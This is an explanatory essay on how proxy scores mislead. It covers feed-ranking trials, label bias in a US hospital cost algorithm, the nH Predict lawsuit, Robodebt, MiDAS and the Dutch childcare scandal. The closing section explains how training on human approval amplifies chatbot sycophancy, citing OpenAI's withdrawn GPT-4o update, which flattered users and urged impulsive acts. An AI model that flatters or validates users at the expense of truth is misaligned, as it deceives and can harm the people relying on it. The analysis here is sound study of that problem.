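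The gap between 0.25 and 0.06 has several possible causes. The trials differed in what they measured and in what participants had to give up. Participants also know when they have given up social media, and may report feeling better because they expect to. This bias is harder to avoid when people choose the break themselves, as in *Social media detox and youth mental health*, which followed 373 people aged 18 to 24 through an optional week off. The study found a benefit, but several psychologists thought it had limited value because it lacked a randomly assigned control group, according to The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025).

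According to the same article, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others see the smartphone as the cause of young people's worsening mental health. Many specialists reply that the evidence is mixed and that what young people do online seems to matter more than how long they spend there. If so, which posts a feed shows could matter even where total screen time does not.

Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people whose social media use seriously impairs their lives, but not for the vast majority. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a critical commentary on the verdicts against Meta and YouTube, quotes this view. A small average effect is compatible with it, because an average improvement of 0.06 SD could mean 0.6 SD for one user in ten and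 nothing for the rest. The average alone cannot show whether that happened.

There is less experimental evidence on younger teenagers. In a month-long British pilot, 309 families tried a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, or the removal of certain apps. The UK government technology department's *Social media restriction pilots* (DSIT, 2026) describes the pilot as a qualitative study based on interviews before and after. According to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, platforms such as Snapchat have become a main way for teenagers to stay in touch, so losing them has a downside. Born in Bradford (2026), a long-running study of families in northern England, planned to start a large randomised trial of restrictions on 12- to 15-year-olds in September 2026, with results due in spring or summer 2027.

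### The proxy or the platform

Even a clear result from Bradford would not show whether ranking is the cause, because a teenager who leaves Instagram also loses messages from friends and gains an hour in the evening. So far, changing how feeds rank posts has not measurably changed adults' wellbeing, while leaving the platform has improved it slightly. Taken at face value, this suggests that using social media at all affects mood more than the ranking does. But the rankings in the six-month trial worked mostly with posts that the platforms' systems had already selected, and only on desktop computers, so they were a weak test of what a very different feed might do.

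The findings on political attitudes also have more than one possible explanation. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier experiment found less polarisation among people who left Facebook in 2018, whereas switching off its ranking in 2020 had no such effect. Being on the platform may matter more than the order of the posts, or the ranking may already have shaped whom people followed, so that switching it off came too late.

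X's conservative tilt does not have to come from ranking by engagement either. The company makes other choices about its feed, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts affect people, but in their data hostile posts drew no more engagement than milder political posts. Political posts as a whole drew more engagement than other posts, so a feed ranked by engagement may spread hostility mainly by showing people more politics.

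The Bluesky experiment best isolates the effect of ranking by a proxy, in this case engagement, because the researchers controlled the ranking and could compare it with a chronological feed on the same platform. It supports the claim that ranking by engagement changes what people see and how hostile they think others are. After the election, users of the feed that ranked extreme accounts lower also enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed.

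If hostile posts keep people scrolling, people should spend less time on a feed with fewer of them. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant drop in their preprint, though The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the six-month trial, the new rankings together cut daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase on X implies that at least some of what X's own ranking promoted was not good at holding people's attention.

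## Scores that predict the wrong thing

A feed's effect on people is hard to isolate because many other things influence them too. Scoring systems are often easier to study, since a single number sorts people and the records show who fell on each side of the cut-off. Researchers have used these records to find an error that ordinary accuracy tests miss. A model can predict its label well for everyone and still misjudge many people, because the label differs from what the score is meant to measure.

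Suppose a hospital wants to give extra help to its sickest patients and uses a model to find them. Illness turns into a decision in four steps:

1. **Record.** A patient falls ill and sees a doctor, and the hospital sends a bill. Someone equally ill who can't get time off work leaves a thinner record.
2. **Label.** The records have no column for "illness", so the model's makers pick a column that does exist, such as next year's total cost.
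3. **Score.** The model learns which patients tend to cost more. The better it learns, the more faithfully it reproduces the gap in the records.
4. **Threshold.** Patients above the cut-off get a nurse and patients just below it don't.

In this example, the unequal treatment happens before any model is built. The choice of label then determines how much it affects the score, because some labels depend more on access to care than others do.

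### Two equally ill patients

In an invented example, patients A and B each have four chronic conditions of the same severity. A lives near the hospital and sees specialists. B lives two hours away, works shifts and goes to the hospital only when symptoms get bad. The model predicts that each patient's cost next year will equal last year's, and the hospital helps anyone with a predicted cost above $15,000.

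| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Cost last year | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Predicted cost next year | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Gets extra help | Yes | No |
| Actual cost next year | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The predictions are exactly right, so testing the model's accuracy would reveal no fault. But A's conditions cost $5,000 each and B's cost $2,500, so someone in A's circumstances needs more than three conditions to get help, while someone in B's needs more than six. If the hospital ranked patients by number of conditions, A and B would tie.

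Let R be the score, C the cost and H the level of illness, and let a and b be two groups of patients. The model treats the groups alike on cost if E[C | R, a] = E[C | R, b], meaning that patients with the same score go on to cost the same on average in both groups. The hospital needs E[H | R, a] = E[H | R, b], meaning that patients with the same score are equally ill on average in both groups. If the first equation holds but one group incurs lower costs at the same level of illness, the second equation fails.

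### Cost as the label for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

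The researchers studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Diagnoses depend on who sees a doctor, but test results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia at equal scores. The difference in diabetes severity alone was of a size that other studies link to 30% higher mortality.

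To estimate how this affected admissions, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients from above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The tool was trained to predict total medical cost, and Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

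Obermeyer and colleagues offer several reasons why equally ill people might cost different amounts even when all are insured. Poorer patients may lack transport or childcare, or may not know when to seek treatment. The relationship between doctor and patient also matters. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those who got a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

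The tool's makers had left race out of the inputs, but this did not help because the costs themselves differed between the two groups, and the tool used costs as its label and, for earlier years, as an input. Adding race would have changed little, since the cost predictions were already about right for both groups. A model that is neither given people's race nor designed to discriminate can still reproduce a gap that other people's decisions have left in the records.

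Cost was a defensible choice because sicker patients cost more on average and saving money was one of the programme's aims. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, and the tool worked by that standard.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

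| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The third model's top group accounted for less of the costs and more of the illness than the first model's, and its Black share was nearly twice as high. That share was still well below the simulation's 46.5%. One likely reason is that the simulation used patients' actual illnesses during the year, which can't be known in advance. The label is also imperfect, because it leaves out undiagnosed conditions.

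The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Using the same inputs and training method with a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Later research has looked for ways to spot a bad label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a measure of how readily a model learns from each group's data. Black and White patients in the high-risk group differed clearly on this measure when the label was total cost (0.47, confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). The difference was no longer statistically significant when the label was chronic conditions, but differences between the groups remained among lower-risk patients.

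*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs, as well as labels, matters in the same kind of programme. For example, distance from the nearest clinic may predict little about how ill someone is but a lot about how much they will spend. Adding it would make a cost model more accurate and could widen the gap between A and B. Developers who add every input that improves accuracy can therefore increase the harm from a biased label.

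### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Even a useful prediction can cause harm if an institution treats it as a limit. Patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, of doing this with nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool estimates, among other things, how long someone leaving hospital will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public scheme for older Americans.

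According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a critical account of the case, nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million others. Its estimate of the patient's stay reflects how long similar people stayed. Medicare coverage, however, depends on whether this patient needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only a skilled nursing facility can provide. Past stays are evidence of that need, but they also depend on what insurers were willing to pay for and whether someone at home could help.

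The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. The lawsuit, filed in November 2023, alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse coverage.

The claim about pressure on staff comes from the news outlet STAT. InsuranceNewsNet, in *Minnesota judge*, summarises STAT's report that internal documents set clinical employees a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Potter adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline. The goal presumably applied to averages, because 1% of a 20-day projection is less than five hours. Such a target would also make the tool look more accurate than it was, because stays that staff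 ended near the predicted date would count as correct predictions.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything about coverage. *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (UnitedHealth Group, 2026) describes the tool as an aid to planning a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care in time. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists by the company's description, can approve care but not refuse it. Only the company's doctors, about 122 of them, can refuse care, and the company maintains that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. A spokesperson told Becker’s that the lawsuit "has no merit" (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

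The company says coordinators use the prediction to help decide when to review whether a stay should continue, although their clinical judgement determines the final schedule. An early predicted discharge could therefore prompt an early review, even if the doctor who then refuses coverage never sees the prediction.

### What the denial and appeal figures can show

The best-known number in the case is a "90% error rate". The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients who lost coverage, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those figures would not show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while some of the sickest may be unable to.

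Reversals are also common across Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that its insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. KFF, a health policy research organisation, suggests that insurers may sometimes reverse a refusal to avoid an outside review, because losing there lowers a plan's quality rating. A reversal therefore does not prove that the first decision was wrong. But if few people appeal, an insurer can refuse a great deal of care that it would not defend on appeal.

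*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, examined denials by UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The American Hospital Association (2024) reports that from 2019 to 2022, all three refused advance approval for care after a hospital stay far more often than for other care. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate rose each year as it automated parts of the process, according to Axios (2024). A federal court has since cited the Senate report as confirming that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

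The timing supports the patients' suspicion but does not prove it. NaviHealth began reviewing cases for UnitedHealth in July 2019, the same month the company started using the tool, so new reviewers and policies could explain the rise as well as the predictions could. The Senate figures are about permission to enter a facility, whereas Lokken lost coverage during his stay. They also seem to cover rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict.

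The Senate staff accused the insurers of targeting costly stays to boost profits. If that is true, the insurers harmed patients to save money.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so either side could win regardless of whether the tool's predictions were accurate.

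In a March 2026 *Order*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, the savings the company expected and how it evaluated coordinators. The court did not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage. By August the two sides were arguing over a late defence to the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). Expert reports and a request to certify the case as a class action were still to come. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

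### Arrests as the label for crime

Arrest records have the same weakness as medical bills. Police forces and courts that want to predict crime have data only on the crime that someone recorded, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that this partly reflects closer scrutiny of some groups. Leaving wrongful arrests aside,

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence).

Suppose two people each have a 10% chance of committing an offence. One lives where police make an arrest for 40% of such offences, and the other where they make one for 20%. Their chances of arrest are 4% and 2%, so a model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the first person as twice the risk. If the police then send more patrols to the first area, they will make more arrests there, and the new data will seem to justify the decision.

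The medical cost score made people who got less care look healthier than they were, so they missed out on help. A score based on arrests makes people whom the police watch more closely look more dangerous than they are, which may attract still more police attention. This error is also harder to detect, because Obermeyer and colleagues could check the cost score against blood tests, but no comparable test reveals offences that the police never found. Surveys that ask people about their own offences help somewhat, if people answer honestly. The problem is probably smaller for crimes that victims nearly always report than for drug possession, which police find mainly where they search.

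### Are people better judges?

A doctor who offers extra help only to patients who come in often will also favour A over B, and may not realise it.

In the care-management study, doctors could look beyond the score, but their review did little to make up for the poorly chosen label. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

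The patients who joined the programme accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions at the hospital. Giving the same number of places to the patients with the highest predicted cost would have covered 4.7%, and giving them to those with the worst predicted health would have covered 7.6%. These simulations ignore practical limits on who could join, such as which clinic a patient attended, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. Even so, the cost score, despite its faulty label, may have been better at finding illness than the selection process that used it.

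A label can also be easier to correct than a habit of judgement. The manufacturer could measure the error across millions of patients and remove most of it by changing the label, whereas retraining thousands of doctors would take years and might not work. But someone has to examine the model first, and outside researchers seldom get as much access as Obermeyer and colleagues, who had the tool's inputs, predictions and objective, together with patients' medical records. In the nH Predict case, the court did not require UnitedHealth to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code.

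## Automated accusations of fraud and debt

UnitedHealth's patients say they lost care they needed because of a prediction. Benefit agencies use similar tools to decide whom to suspect, and a mistake can leave someone who has done nothing wrong with a debt or an accusation of fraud. Even a fairly accurate tool produces many *false positives* (people it wrongly flags) when what it looks for is rare.

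### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that 1% of one million claimants cheat. A tool catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claimants | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

About 86% of the people flagged are innocent (49,500 out of 57,500). The tool is right about 94.9% of all claimants, which sounds impressive, but a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 99%. If p is the share of claimants who cheat, c the share of cheats the tool catches and f the share of honest people it wrongly flags, then

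innocent share of those flagged = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + cp).

If 10% of claimants cheated, only 36% of the people flagged would be innocent. If 1% cheated, f, the share of innocent claimants who are flagged, would have to fall below about 0.8% for most of the people flagged to be guilty.

A flag may do little harm if staff treat it only as a reason to check the file. Suppose a caseworker who hasn't seen the score checks every flagged file, and makes errors at the same rates as the tool but independently of it. After that check, 6,400 cheats and 2,475 innocent people would still be suspected of fraud.

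But an agency can reverse the burden of proof, so that a flagged person owes money unless they can show otherwise. Suppose half of the innocent people flagged can't do so, perhaps because the letter went to an old address or a former employer has closed. The agency then bills 24,750 innocent people and at most 8,000 cheats.

A savings target makes matters worse. If the agency demands the same sum from everyone it charges and counts the demands as savings, about three-quarters of its savings come from people who owed nothing. Improving the tool so that it wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants instead of 5% would cut the number of innocent people charged to 4,950. It would also cut recorded savings by 60%, so the improvement would count as worse performance against the target.

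### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from people whose tax records suggested they had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The Department of Human Services designed it, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, it pursued supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication.

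Australian benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The scheme therefore used the annual figure divided by 26 as a proxy for fortnightly earnings. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, lose the job and claim benefit for the second half. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

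| Per fortnight | First half (working) | Second half (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | No claim | A$600 |
| Benefit due according to the average | No claim | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent debt comes to A$5,850, although the claimant reported everything correctly. Someone who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would get the same bill, so the average can't be used to distinguish honest people with irregular work from dishonest people with steady jobs.

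Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the department's data for the Commission, wrote in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings through the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people who don't work standard hours, and especially for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. A student who finishes a course in November and starts work in January spends about half the tax year on benefits and half on wages.

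The software matched two sets of records, divided by 26 and worked out the difference, which didn't require machine learning. Officials made the choices that turned a bad estimate into a debt. Before Robodebt, staff used a mismatch as a lead and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department asked claimants to explain the mismatch, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier, and relied on the average if they didn't. Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

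Officials had plenty of warning. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Whiteford told ANU Reporter, his university's magazine, that he had warned about the averaging in 2017 and had thought "they can't possibly have done that".

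Tribunal members also rejected averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department did not appeal, so these cases did not take the question of legality to a higher court. In 2018 an outside law firm's draft opinion concluded that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it in draft.

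The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. By then, some people had gone without food to pay. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted Holmes's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the Commission also criticised the bodies meant to catch such failures, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office.

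In 2020 the government promised to repay A$721 million. A class action settlement the next year added A$112 million, but it predated the Commission's findings, and lawyers reopened it. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants share A$475 million of that, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the sum it had tried to collect.

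In August, the company that had funded the class action went to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September, parliament exempted the compensation from tax and from income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*; OPAX legislative record, 2026, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*). Without the income-test exemption, a payment for wrongly calculated income could have counted as income and reduced the recipient's benefit.

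### Michigan's MiDAS

Like Robodebt, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) was used to claim that people owed money, but it was also used to accuse them of fraud. *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* (Malik, Viljanen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the state's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in October 2013 as part of an austerity budget. It replaced a 30-year-old computer system and 400 employees who had reviewed claims and looked into discrepancies. Private companies built it, and trade secrecy protected its design.

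MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with other records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. Some discrepancies came from the same averaging mistake as in Australia. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over the 13 weeks, so someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter appeared to have been earning while claiming. The system sent flagged claimants a questionnaire, and those who didn't answer within ten days could end up with a fraud finding that no staff member had looked at.

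The agency doubled its fraud findings and took back a record US$56.9 million in 2015. Malik and colleagues cite an estimate that 85% of the findings were false. They call this a false positive rate, which normally means the share of honest claimants who were accused, but it is the share of accusations that were wrong. Its closeness to the 86% in the worked example is a coincidence, because the example assumes occasional errors among a huge number of honest people, whereas MiDAS repeated the same faulty inferences wherever the records fitted them.

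The agency's own review in 2017 covered about 40,000 findings made by the software alone and again found 85% of them wrong. Of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much human review helped. But the 44% error rate suggests that having a person somewhere in the process is a weak safeguard.

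Under state law and policy, officials seized tax refunds and took money from people's wages, and some of the accused lost their homes. Malik and colleagues report that fewer people appealed than expected because the procedure was confusing, and that those who did appeal waited longer because the accusations had overwhelmed the hearing system. The state had cut 400 jobs, and part of the savings came from removing staff who would have noticed the problems.

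Michigan later restored human review in fraud cases and changed its law. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the accused could seek damages for violations of due process, the right to a fair procedure. The state agreed to settle for US$20 million the same year, nine years after MiDAS began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the decisions depended less on software and more on the law. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and can reclaim it. After a scandal over organised benefit fraud led politicians to demand a harder line, the tax authority began in 2013 to score applications with a risk model, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality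 unlawful and discriminatory.

The model did not set anyone's debt, and many families got into trouble without a high score, because investigators who suspected a childcare agency could stop payments to all its customers. Most of the ruin came from the repayment demands that followed. If a family received €10,000 towards childcare costing €12,000 but could prove it had paid only €1,500 of its own €2,000 share, the authority would reclaim the full €10,000 rather than an amount proportional to the missing €500. The authority defended this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Officials could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which ruled out an ordinary payment plan.

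These rules greatly increased the harm from any selection error. If the authority had asked only for the €500, an honest parent whom the model wrongly flagged might have faced nothing worse than an afternoon of paperwork.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). Recognised parents get at least €30,000, and about €40,400 on average. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, according to the minister's answers in the lower house of parliament's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

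Deciding which parents should be compensated has also produced errors in both directions. A quick first check missed 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 other parents had wrongly received compensation, and that senior officials had ignored internal warnings. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the findings. The ministry replied that nobody could give a sound figure without reassessing every file, and the government won't reclaim the money. If NRC is right, the generous rules also slowed help for the real victims.

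Courts have issued 17,937 orders for the recovery agency to decide a case by a set date, and the agency missed 14,083 of those deadlines. The government wants to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. But the foundation handling many claims for further damages was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needs to reach 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Enneking (2026) reported in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that a bill sent to parliament in October would set clearer steps and deadlines.

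### Where indifference is too kind a word

None of this software included a measure of claimants' welfare, so λ = 0 in the formula P + λW. It is harder to judge how much weight the institutions that ran it gave to that welfare.

If the proxy metric P is the amount of money an agency demands, a false debt raises it as much as a true debt of the same size. Taking money from people who didn't owe it was therefore a means to Robodebt's savings, not a side effect. That alone doesn't show whether the scheme was hostile.

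One way to tell whether harm is intended is to see whether it continues once it no longer raises the proxy. In late 2019 a court challenge made it clear that the averaged debts could not be defended legally, and the government soon stopped averaging. Officials who wanted to hurt claimants would have had a reason to look for another method. Holmes writes in the preface that public servants went to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", which points to a different motive.

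This makes hostility unlikely, but it doesn't show that the officials were merely indifferent. In 2015 an official could perhaps have believed that the averages were roughly right, but that became much harder to believe after lawyers and tribunals had rejected the method. A person who leaves an unwelcome legal opinion in draft has noticed the problem and decided not to deal with it. Strawson's "contemptuous disregard" describes that better than indifference does, and a lawyer might call it recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk with other people's interests. The description doesn't fit everyone involved, since many staff who carried out the scheme never saw the advice.

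The Dutch model shows a limit of the formula, which uses a single λ for everybody and so can't represent unequal weights. A model can use nationality without ill will, simply because it seems to predict errors. But an institution that accepts foreign nationality as a ground for suspicion may be giving some parents' interests less weight than others'.

In November 2026, a court in The Hague held the Dutch State liable to the children of a mother caught up in the benefits scandal, as Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports. The State had already accepted liability to the mother. The tax authority had reclaimed large sums from her over eight years, partly by withholding her other benefits, and the debts had snowballed. The court ruled that the family's severe financial distress was foreseeable and that the State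 had not taken enough account of the children's interests. It did not need to find that anyone wished the children harm. The court has yet to set the damages, and it stressed that the case was exceptional and that the ruling does not cover every child in the scandal.

### A model that selects claims for review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions. The reviews look for any mistake in a claim, so they can also find underpayments, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains.

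The parliamentary record does not confirm the test. In October a Conservative MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion staff had upheld and how the results differed between groups such as ethnic minorities or disabled people. The department's reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the news report, because a review can lead to a fraud investigation but is not one itself.

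The same reply mentions a commitment to save £14.6 billion from work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31, partly through more of these reviews, and puts benefit fraud at 2.2%. If 2.2% of claims were fraudulent and the model were as accurate as the tool in the worked example, about 74% of the people it flagged would be innocent of fraud. The share of reviews that found nothing wrong would be lower, because reviews also find honest mistakes.

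Britain's arrangement is closer to Amsterdam's Smart Check than to Robodebt, because a flag leads to a check by staff rather than straight to a bill. The harm from a wrong flag then depends on what happens to people who can't produce the documents in time, and on how often the model picks the same people. A model's errors aren't random. If it mistakes some lasting feature of a person's life for a sign of risk, it can flag that person every year, however often staff find the claim in order. By comparison, if a tool wrongly flagged a random 5% of honest claimants each year, only about one in 900 of them would face three or more reviews in five years.

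Repeated reviews can do serious harm even when no model is involved. In December 2026 a disabled woman told Disability News Service that the department had kept reviewing her claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts (*DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman*, 2026). Nothing indicates that the new model selected her. The department could publish the figures Spencer asked for on the people the model does select, along with how many earlier reviews of each person found nothing wrong.

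## Chatbots and agents that are trained or judged by a score

Robodebt's software applied a formula that officials had written, whereas developers train a chatbot to give answers that people approve of instead of specifying how it should answer each question. Approval is only a proxy for being helped, since a user may approve of an answer because it is useful or flattering.

### How approval becomes a score

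Training begins with a language model that has learned to continue text. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, developers first tune it on examples of good answers. They then have it write answers of its own, score them, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the score comes from human preferences, the method works like this:

1. **Comparison.** People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
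2. **Reward model.** A second model learns to predict those choices. It gives each answer a reward r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).
3. **Optimisation.** Training shifts the chatbot towards answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or good judgement. Chatbots can learn it from the human preferences used to train them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

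*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that the third step can turn a slight bias into a strong one. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a user states a false belief, and the chatbot agrees 20% of the time before this training. All agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers get another. If people prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.6/0.4)ᵏ = 1.5ᵏ, where k is the strength of optimisation. The chatbot then agrees 27% of the time at k = 1, 65% at k = 5 and 94% at k = 10. If people instead preferred corrections in 60% of comparisons, it would agree less than 1% of the time at k = 10.

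People's bias towards validating answers seems to be mild. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. This counts against the idea that people simply reward flattery. Even so, a mild bias is enough to do damage in chatbots if the reward model doesn't learn when agreement is deserved.

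### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing the update. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

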